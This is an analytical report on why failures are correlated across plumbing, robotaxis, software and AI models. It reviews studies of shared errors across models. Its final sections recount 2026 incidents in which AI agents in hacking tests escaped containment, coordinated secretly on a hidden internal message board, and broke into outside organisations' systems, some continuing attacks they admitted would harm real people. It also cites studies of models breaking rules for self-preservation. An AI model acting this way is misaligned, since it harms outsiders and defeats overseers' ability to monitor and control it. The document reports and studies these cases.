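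The first householder with a burst polybutylene pipe could not have known whether to blame the plumber or the plastic. Even 41 homes in one development would not have settled it, since the same installer might have worked on all of them. The material becomes the better explanation when pipes fail in houses with different builders and plumbers. Lawyers at Moriarty, a firm that represented homeowners, say the settlement covered about 600 times as many consumers as a defence lawyer had first claimed were affected. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, and it counts every home with the pipe, whether or not it leaked. Still, the first known leaks may be a poor guide to how many houses have the same material.

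Local rules affected who had the pipe. When the judge approved the settlement, the Los Angeles Times reported that builders had put it into about 40,000 homes in San Diego County, but that the city of Los Angeles had never approved it. A plumber in Los Angeles who followed the code avoided the problem without needing to understand the chemistry of plastics.

Lead pipe could poison a family even when a careful plumber installed it to code. Lead pipe and lead solder were accepted practice for generations, and Chicago's code required lead for the pipes that joined most houses to the water main until 1986, when Congress banned lead pipe and solder from new drinking-water plumbing.

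Lead poisoning also develops slowly, and lead in water has no taste, so householders had no obvious warning like a flood. One sick child would have been weak evidence, because many other things could have caused the same symptoms. Researchers had to test water and blood in many homes to establish that lead was the common cause. The amount of lead in tap water still varied from house to house, partly because some water dissolves more of it.

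### What plumbing's record supports

People kept using plumbing after these failures. The Congress Hotel rebuilt its pipes, and builders and plumbers switched to other materials. The failures were evidence against a plastic, a metal and certain fixture designs, not against piping water into houses. Someone defending the soundness of AI could draw a stronger argument from this history than from the flooded house, because plumbing remained worth having after failures that many installers shared.

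The history gives much less support to the claims that other companies are not implicated and that an industry needs no new rules. In Chicago, investigators searched for infected workers and left the real source in place for months. People can trust an unfamiliar plumber today partly because officials later inspected buildings where nobody had fallen ill and then changed the rules for everyone. Filtered and chlorinated water and older codes also helped. But a company that compares itself to a plumber is relying on a reputation that plumbers have partly because people refused to treat each failure as one plumber's mistake.

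A plumbing failure can reveal a general problem that is more dangerous in some buildings than in others. Cronkright and Miller urged officials to assess the hazard in local buildings before spending money on repairs. In one New York office building, the staff shut down the pumps at night to save money, and the pipes were under a partial vacuum about 25% of the time. Another building had fixtures with twice the hazard rating, but its pressure was so steady that Cronkright and Miller considered the danger negligible.

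## What makes many AI systems fail together?

Plumbers who had never met installed the same leaky plastic and the same hazardous washbasins. AI systems can have far more in common. Some run exactly the same software, some learned from the same text, and others share only a supplier. The lesson of one failure applies to more or fewer systems depending on which of these shared elements caused it.

### Copies and products built on them

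Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the same driving software in thousands of cars. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded stretch of road. The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). According to the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recalled cars may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo identified them from its records of the software on each car. Because they shared this software, one car's mistake was evidence about all of them, and Waymo did not have to wait for others to reach deep water. A taxi firm would have learned little about its other drivers from the same mistake by one human driver.

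Even identical cars don't usually fail at the same moment, because they are in different places doing different things. The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 put many Waymo cars in the same situation. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

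Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a blackout, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for help at once that requests backed up and waiting cars added to the congestion. One car asking for help is harmless, so years of ordinary driving would not have exposed the problem. The blackout was evidence about the whole fleet and the size of its remote team.

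Many companies build on a model they rent from a lab, so products with different names can contain the same model. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, note that errors and biases in language models pass into the applications that depend on them. Suppose a bank's help desk and a clinic's booking assistant both use a model that confuses 3 April with 4 March. Their mistakes would look unrelated to customers, but the bank's failure would be evidence about the clinic's assistant because both use the faulty model. It would not be evidence if the fault were in the bank's own database.

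### Separate makers, similar mistakes

Labs that train their own models still use much of the same text and similar methods. Whether separately built systems make the same mistakes is an old question in software engineering. In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, which means having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions side by side, and taking the majority answer. The method is only as reliable as promised if the versions fail independently.

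The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed an acceptance test of 200 cases and then ran on one million more.

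Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times in the million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university did not explain the overlap. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people into the same error. They limited their conclusion to this one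 problem. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle. This mistake occurred across companies and programming languages.

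Shared training data could explain why AI systems fail together, and Ron and colleagues list it among the possible influences. But the programs that students wrote in the original experiment also failed together, and the students had no training data in the AI sense. So when models from two companies make the same error, the cause may be shared training data or a task that is hard for anyone. An error caused by the data is evidence about every model trained on it, while an error caused by the task's difficulty is evidence about anyone who attempts the task, including people.

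Correlated failures made N-version programming less valuable, but it still helped. More than half of the 48 programs never failed, and a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

Training methods are harder to isolate. Labs commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If it can complete a task by cheating, training may reward the cheating. Such a failure would be evidence about any model trained with similar rewards, at any company.

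Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, looked for the causes of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. It found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured finishing the task, and pursued the task recklessly. Adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced the biased interpretation, so the mix of training appears to matter. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning. Since all the models came from one company, these incidents alone are not enough to determine whether another lab's methods would produce the same faults.

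### Shared tests and suppliers

Companies can also share a fault outside their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how several labs' models reached outside systems during tests that one firm, Irregular, had misconfigured. A fault like that is evidence about every company using the same test environment. Irregular's misconfiguration does not explain the break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that in that case OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet through an unknown vulnerability.

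AI systems that have little else in common can fail together if they share a supplier. Mogull (2026) points out in *Downwind of the Labs* that when a major Amazon or Microsoft cloud region fails, a large part of the internet fails with it. Rival AI products that run in that region would stop together even if nothing was wrong with their models, so we would learn something about the supplier's customers but nothing about AI.

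The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a failure of this kind in ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows, and regularly updates it with files describing new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one of these files required the program to check 21 pieces of data, but the program had only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, the computer crashed.

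The file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organizations, and airlines had to ground flights. Whether a company's computers crashed depended on whether they had received the file and had little to do with how competent its own staff were.

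The mismatch had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's tests and several earlier files had not exposed it because they all accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never needed to read that value. The company could not tell from those successful releases what would happen when a file required the program to read it.

### Systems that act on one another

AI systems can fail together without sharing a component if one can pass trouble to the next. This is more like Chaucer's rotten apple, which spoils the apples around it, than a defective valve. Fortune (2026) reported that before the July break-in, OpenAI's models used an internal message board to communicate and help each other with tasks without the company's knowledge. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), warned that personal agents connected through email, Slack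 and shared documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. When trouble can spread this way, one system's failure is evidence about any system that can receive its messages and act on them, even one built quite differently.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to expect failures for which no single party is responsible. He developed it in *Normal Accidents*, after investigating the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Bianchi and colleagues apply his argument to AI. Small faults are common, and each is harmless by itself, but in a complex system they can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others, the combined failure can spread before anyone stops it. If the system runs for long enough,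 such a combination will eventually occur.

If Perrow is right, looking for the bad plumber may be a mistake, because every worker may have done an ordinary job. Back-siphonage is a small example from plumbing, because it usually requires several conditions to coincide.

Large AI models are complex. Bianchi and colleagues note that older translation software worked in separate steps with checks between them, whereas a modern system does everything in one network that people cannot easily inspect. They conceded in 2023 that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another. That is less true now that agents exchange messages and act on them.

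Perrow's argument is a limited guide to AI incidents. It predicts that an accident will happen but not when, so a long period without one could not refute it. The CrowdStrike outage also shows that an accident can fit his description and still be preventable. Several small faults combined to cause the outage, but a simple check on the number of inputs would have stopped the crash, and releasing the file to a few machines first would have limited the damage.

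How tightly a system is coupled is partly a design choice. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that if engineers ever connect a language model to a car's controls, they should make a person confirm each operation. But confirmation steps can also add coupling. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars requested confirmation as a safety check, which linked cars that were otherwise driving separately by putting them all in the same queue.

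### What correlation does to a safety record

The effect of shared causes on a group's record can be calculated. Suppose there are N systems, each with a probability p of failing in a given year, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, their failures are independent, and if r is 1, they all fail or all survive. The average number of failures is Np in every case. What changes is the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average:

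Variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent systems. The part inside them accounts for pairs failing together. Each system has N − 1 others to fail with, so even a small correlation matters in a large group.

With 1,000 systems and a 1% chance of failure, the average is 10 failures a year. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows the typical size of the swing:

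| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 1 |

The last column is N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r], the number of independent systems that would give an equally good estimate of the failure rate. When r is 0.1, this number stays below 10 no matter how many systems there are.

A swing of about 32 around an average of 10 usually means many quiet years and a few very bad ones. For example, a city's power might fail in about 9% of years. In those years, each of its 1,000 robotaxis has about an 11% chance of stalling, so about 109 stall on average. In other years, none do. These figures give a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1.

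One failure is now much stronger evidence that others will follow. A single stalled car is evidence that the power is out, so it raises the chance that any other car will stall that year from 1% to about 11%. If the failures were independent, the chance would stay at 1%. In general, the chance rises from p to p + r(1 − p), where p is the original chance of a stall and r is the correlation between stalls.

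A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when cars can fail together. If 1,000 independent cars each had a 1% chance of stalling in a year, a year with no stalls would happen about once in 23,000 years, so one clean year would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. In the city with power cuts, 91% of years are clean, so one clean year is very weak evidence. Adding cars to the fleet wouldn't help. The company would learn more by watching the same cars for many years, or by staging a blackout on a test track.

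A company cannot assume that r is zero, either. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software has to be extremely reliable, testing cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently. The formula is also a simplification, because it gives every pair of systems the same correlation. Two copies of one model are usually more alike than two models from different companies, and the correlation may be high for one kind of failure and close to zero for another.

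### One repair for every copy

Defenders of AI can reply that sameness also makes repairs easier. After the Chicago outbreak, inspectors had to find and remove cross-connections one building at a time. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo had put an interim fix on every affected car by 20 April, the date of the flood incident. The fix tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps.

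When a fault appears in one car at a time, a repair made after the first failure can protect the rest of the fleet, and this advantage may outweigh the harm of correlated failures. A shared repair helps less when a blackout or a bad update reaches every car at once, because it comes after the damage.

A fix also has to reach the copies. Waymo can update its cars because it owns them all, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot update the copies that other people have downloaded. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but by then the affected computers had crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that the recommended workaround generally had to be applied by hand on each machine. CrowdStrike did not have about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July, ten days after the outage.

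Repairs can also miss part of the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The following month, another Waymo car did the same in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, as preliminary findings, that the car stopped and asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but a software update can't change how their human drivers behave.

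Waymo's trouble with closed freeways also returned. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 cars, all of which, the regulator said, could fail to recognize construction zones and ramp closures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled its entire fleet of 4,488, partly because cars had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

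Developers can use an update to repair every copy of a system, but a faulty update can also break them all, as CrowdStrike's did. The company now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and expanding only if those keep working. The copies are deliberately kept different for a short time so that a bad update fails on a few machines before it reaches the rest.

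## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Waymo's cars all ran the same software, so they shared its faults. Rival labs train their models separately, so researchers have to give the models the same tasks to learn how often they fail together. They have mostly used exam questions, forecasts and job applications, where a wrong answer is easy to recognize.

The theory behind these tests concerns monoculture, where many users or companies rely on the same or very similar AI models. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared scoring method can look like the best choice to each employer or lender and still leave society worse off, because those employers or lenders then make the same mistakes. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of a borrower whom every bank rejects because one bank did. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani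 and colleagues studied whether systems built from shared components, such as one underlying model or dataset, shut out the same people.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test so far, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often their wrong answers matched.

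Suppose two models miss the same 30 four-option questions. Each question has three wrong options, so if the models picked among them at random, they would give the same wrong answer on about 10 questions. If they match on 18, their agreement rate is 60%.

On HELM, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

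A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. Two of Meta's Llama models matched on 97% of their shared errors, probably because Meta built one from the other. A Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of theirs, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both for safety could not have told from the names that the second was nearly useless as a check on the first.

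Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM. The researchers' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of shared errors, or about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that takes account of how much probability each model gave to each option.

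Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared errors can still fall. If two models both miss 20 questions in 100 and give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, they share 12 wrong answers. If their successors both miss 5 and give the same wrong answer on 74% of them, they share about 4. Failures would then become rarer as models improve, but each one would be stronger evidence that other companies' models fail in the same way.

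### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

They then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When the employers used different AI models, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used one model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview, but applicants rejected by one employer were still more likely to be rejected by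 the others. Some of the 20% may have been a poor fit for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

Correlated decisions can also have advantages. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can match or beat a variety of separate ones if it combines the judgements of many models. Employers might reasonably choose such a system for its accuracy, but its remaining errors would affect all of them. One wrongly rejected applicant would therefore be a reason to check every employer's decisions.

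### Questions that defeat every model

Results for pairs of models don't show how often models across the industry all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. The best single model missed about 16%, so on roughly a third of the problems it missed, every other model was wrong too. Some of the 17 could be mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same in the data as errors shared by every model.

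Multiple-choice exams can hide this kind of failure, because among dozens of models one will probably guess right. Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and for every question, at least one model answered correctly. Chen then removed the options from some of the questions, which is closer to how people usually use AI at work. Of the 79 that could be fully graded, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

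Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three miss the first question, and each also misses one question that the other two get right. Each model then misses half the questions, and each pair misses a quarter of them together, as expected if their errors were independent. But all three also fail together on a quarter of the questions, while independence predicts an eighth. In Chen's mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the real figure. This happened on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that pairwise studies understate the risk of an industry-wide failure.

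In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar pattern in a task that needs no mathematics. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

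The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula used for the 1,000 robotaxis gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

Copies of a single model do worse, though by less than one might expect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The comparison with Kohli's panel is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that using models from seven developers instead of copies of one model may add less than one independent vote.

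### How much another company's model helps

Several studies have compared models from the same family, usually meaning the same developer, with models from different families:

| Test | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed exam questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder exam questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| True or false claims, first method (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
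| True or false claims, second method (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Changing developer lowers the correlation every time, but never by much. The last two rows come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who studied 15 open-weight models. They used two methods of reading a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity instead of its written answer. They also give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

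Chance both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds.

If two models are each wrong on 20% of claims, independent errors would coincide on 4% of claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8%, and 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at a correlation of 0.36 would lower the overlap from 9.8% to 4.2%, so a more accurate checker from the same developer can be a better safeguard than a less accurate one from a rival. Gorbett and colleagues found that both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in pairs from different families. For pairs from one family, the figure was 9.8% with the first method and 8.4% with the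 second, so the benefit of changing developer was small and inconsistent.

Measuring models' behaviour is a better way to find one that fails differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them in pairs, as a computer zips files. Two answers that compress well together share patterns in how they are constructed. Pairs of models with less in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the association was modest.

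Tieman and Markou then put models into groups of five that answered by majority vote. Groups chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose models were individually just as accurate. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain was small partly because the 38 models, which came from 20 companies, offered little variety.

### What counts as independence

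All these results compare models with a hypothetical set of models that fail independently, and researchers disagree about what that set should look like. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes the most searching criticism. It was written partly by people who helped build the field, including a co-author of the leaderboard study and a co-author of the 2021 theory.

Kim and colleagues assumed that, by chance, a model would be equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. But exam writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose. If one wrong option attracts 80% of those who miss a question and the other two attract 10% each, two independent models would choose the same wrong answer on 66% of the questions they both miss, which is more than the average on HELM.

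Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards using a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as an item to account for some options being more tempting than others. Much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs the correlation became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method learns which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same wrong date from the same web page, a question about that date would just look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition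 of independence can account for any pattern of agreement.

They concluded that the HELM data cannot settle the question. The Hugging Face data show some monoculture, because models with similar patterns of answers tended to come from the same contributors and model families, and differences in subject skills did not explain the grouping.

To avoid this problem, Kohli measured each item's difficulty without using the models, by how much the 100 people who labelled it disagreed. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer scale. That is good evidence that the models have more in common than facing the same hard questions, but an item can be easy for people and hard for any AI. About half the errors on the items that all nine models got wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily.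 The models may all use a looser definition of the word, which would be a less serious fault than shared bad reasoning.

The choice of measure also affects a result about forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, from earlier research.

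Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Leaving those questions out changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

A more serious problem is that Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never met. Unpredictable events therefore push the correlation up. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Spiro found no clear sign that this bias had spread to human forecasters, though the test was too small to rule it out.

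The choice of baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital that wonders whether a backup model would repeat its main model's error should look at the raw overlap, because the backup will also fail on a question that is hard for every model. A regulator who suspects that the labs' common training data caused the error has to separate that cause from the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify their choice of models, questions and baseline, repeat the analysis with several baselines, and investigate any differences in the results.

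### Making errors less alike

Companies could try to make their models fail in different ways from one another. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out mathematically when this is possible for systems that sort cases into two groups, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. They distinguish errors caused by the training data from errors caused by random choices during training.

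It is fairly easy to keep models from sharing errors caused by randomness in training. If a model has a 10% chance of misjudging an applicant because of a random choice in training, three models trained with fresh random choices might all misjudge that applicant only 0.1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that for sufficiently stable and accurate training methods, the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows, even though they all use the same data.

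Gaps in the data are harder to fix. Suppose 1 qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the banks all train their models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that those records include nobody from the group. In that case, every model may reject the group's members, however many times the banks retrain on them. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this, there is no substitute for more independent data.

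Two models trained on separate halves of a dataset are each less accurate than one model trained on all of it, but they may fail together less often than the single model would fail alone. AI labs, however, mostly train on as much of the same public text as they can get. A customer who adds a second lab's model may therefore avoid failures caused by unlucky random choices in the first lab's training, but not failures caused by gaps in the text both labs used. The proofs do not cover chatbots or agents, so how far this holds for them is unknown.

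### From wrong answers to harmful conduct

Exams do not test whether an agent will take a forbidden action to reach its goal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed in simulation a real incident in which an Anthropic model had tried to attack outsiders during a security test. Six of the seven models compared, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A written test would have marked those answers correct, so two companies' models can share a dangerous habit that comparing their wrong answers would not detect.

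Conversely, models that miss the same chemistry questions may behave quite differently as agents. The replay also used a situation where one model had already misbehaved, so it cannot show how often agents' failures coincide in general.

More varied tests give mixed results. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios where nobody asked for anything harmful. It found that risky behaviour was common across models, but its rate varied with the agent's motive, the type of risk, and the model's size and architecture. These rates cannot establish that failures are correlated, because two agents could misbehave equally often but never in the same scenario.

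*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports that misconduct was common across mainstream models but took different forms. When loyalty was at stake, OpenAI's GPT models tended to get around the rules indirectly, and when their own survival was at stake, they tended to break them openly. Some other model families showed the opposite pattern. If different labs' models share a tendency to misbehave but do so in different ways, an incident at one lab is a good reason for the others to check their own models, but a safeguard copied from that lab may miss the problems there.

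Tieman and Markou leave extending their results to agents for future work. To do this, researchers would have to run agents from many labs through the same large set of tasks, chosen without regard to which models had already failed, and publish the results task by task. Others could then calculate how much one agent's violation raises the chance of another's. Researchers could also give people the same tasks and the same pressure to finish, to measure how tempting a violation is without relying on the models.

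Investigators would also need to test each agent under its own company's safeguards, because good monitoring can stop an attack the model attempts. They could then check whether the tasks on which several agents misbehaved in simulation also led to incidents at several companies.

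## Were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 one company's failure or the industry's?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests of hacking skill. All four labs had used the same testing contractor, so there were fewer separate failures than companies, although cases at four labs seem too many to blame on one bad plumber.

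### How the cases came to light

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first of these cases to 12 May. During a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and agents that should have been working alone began using an internal software store as a message board. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, along with agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. In early July the agents overloaded the store. The staff who repaired it did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

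On 8 July the agents rebuilt the board and got back online. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages in one week. About 700 took part in the attack.

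Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to link the attack to the company the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. All six runs took place in test environments built by the contractor, Irregular. Anthropic published the results on 30 July and urged other labs to search their own records.

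On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organizations during one of its tests. OpenAI disclosed a further case from Irregular's tests the same day, and Meta confirmed one on 5 August. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Google was last, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

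The cases became public out of order. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January and Google's three from May. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public first, but at least two other labs had already had one without knowing it.

| Case | What the models had been told | What failed in containment | How the models behaved | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | To solve hacking puzzles in a test without direct internet access | Agents got past the barriers through unknown software flaws | Hundreds joined the attack, but some refused | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
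| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | That they were in a simulation with no internet access | The internet connection was open by mistake | One model stopped on recognizing that its target was real, but others went on | Anthropic searched its records |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | That they had no internet access | The same mistake | Broke into a real site with the fictional target's name | Irregular told OpenAI |
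| Meta, Irregular's test | A fictional target's name and its place in the test network | The same mistake | Broke into an outside service | Irregular told the labs in late July |
| Google, Irregular's test | To get information from a fictional company | The same mistake | Got into three companies' systems, then stopped | Irregular told the labs in late July, and a newspaper approached Google in September |
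| Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI's test | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet | The connection was open on purpose, with no live monitoring | Acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

The entry for Meta's instructions relies on Irregular's general description of the test.

### One contractor and four labs

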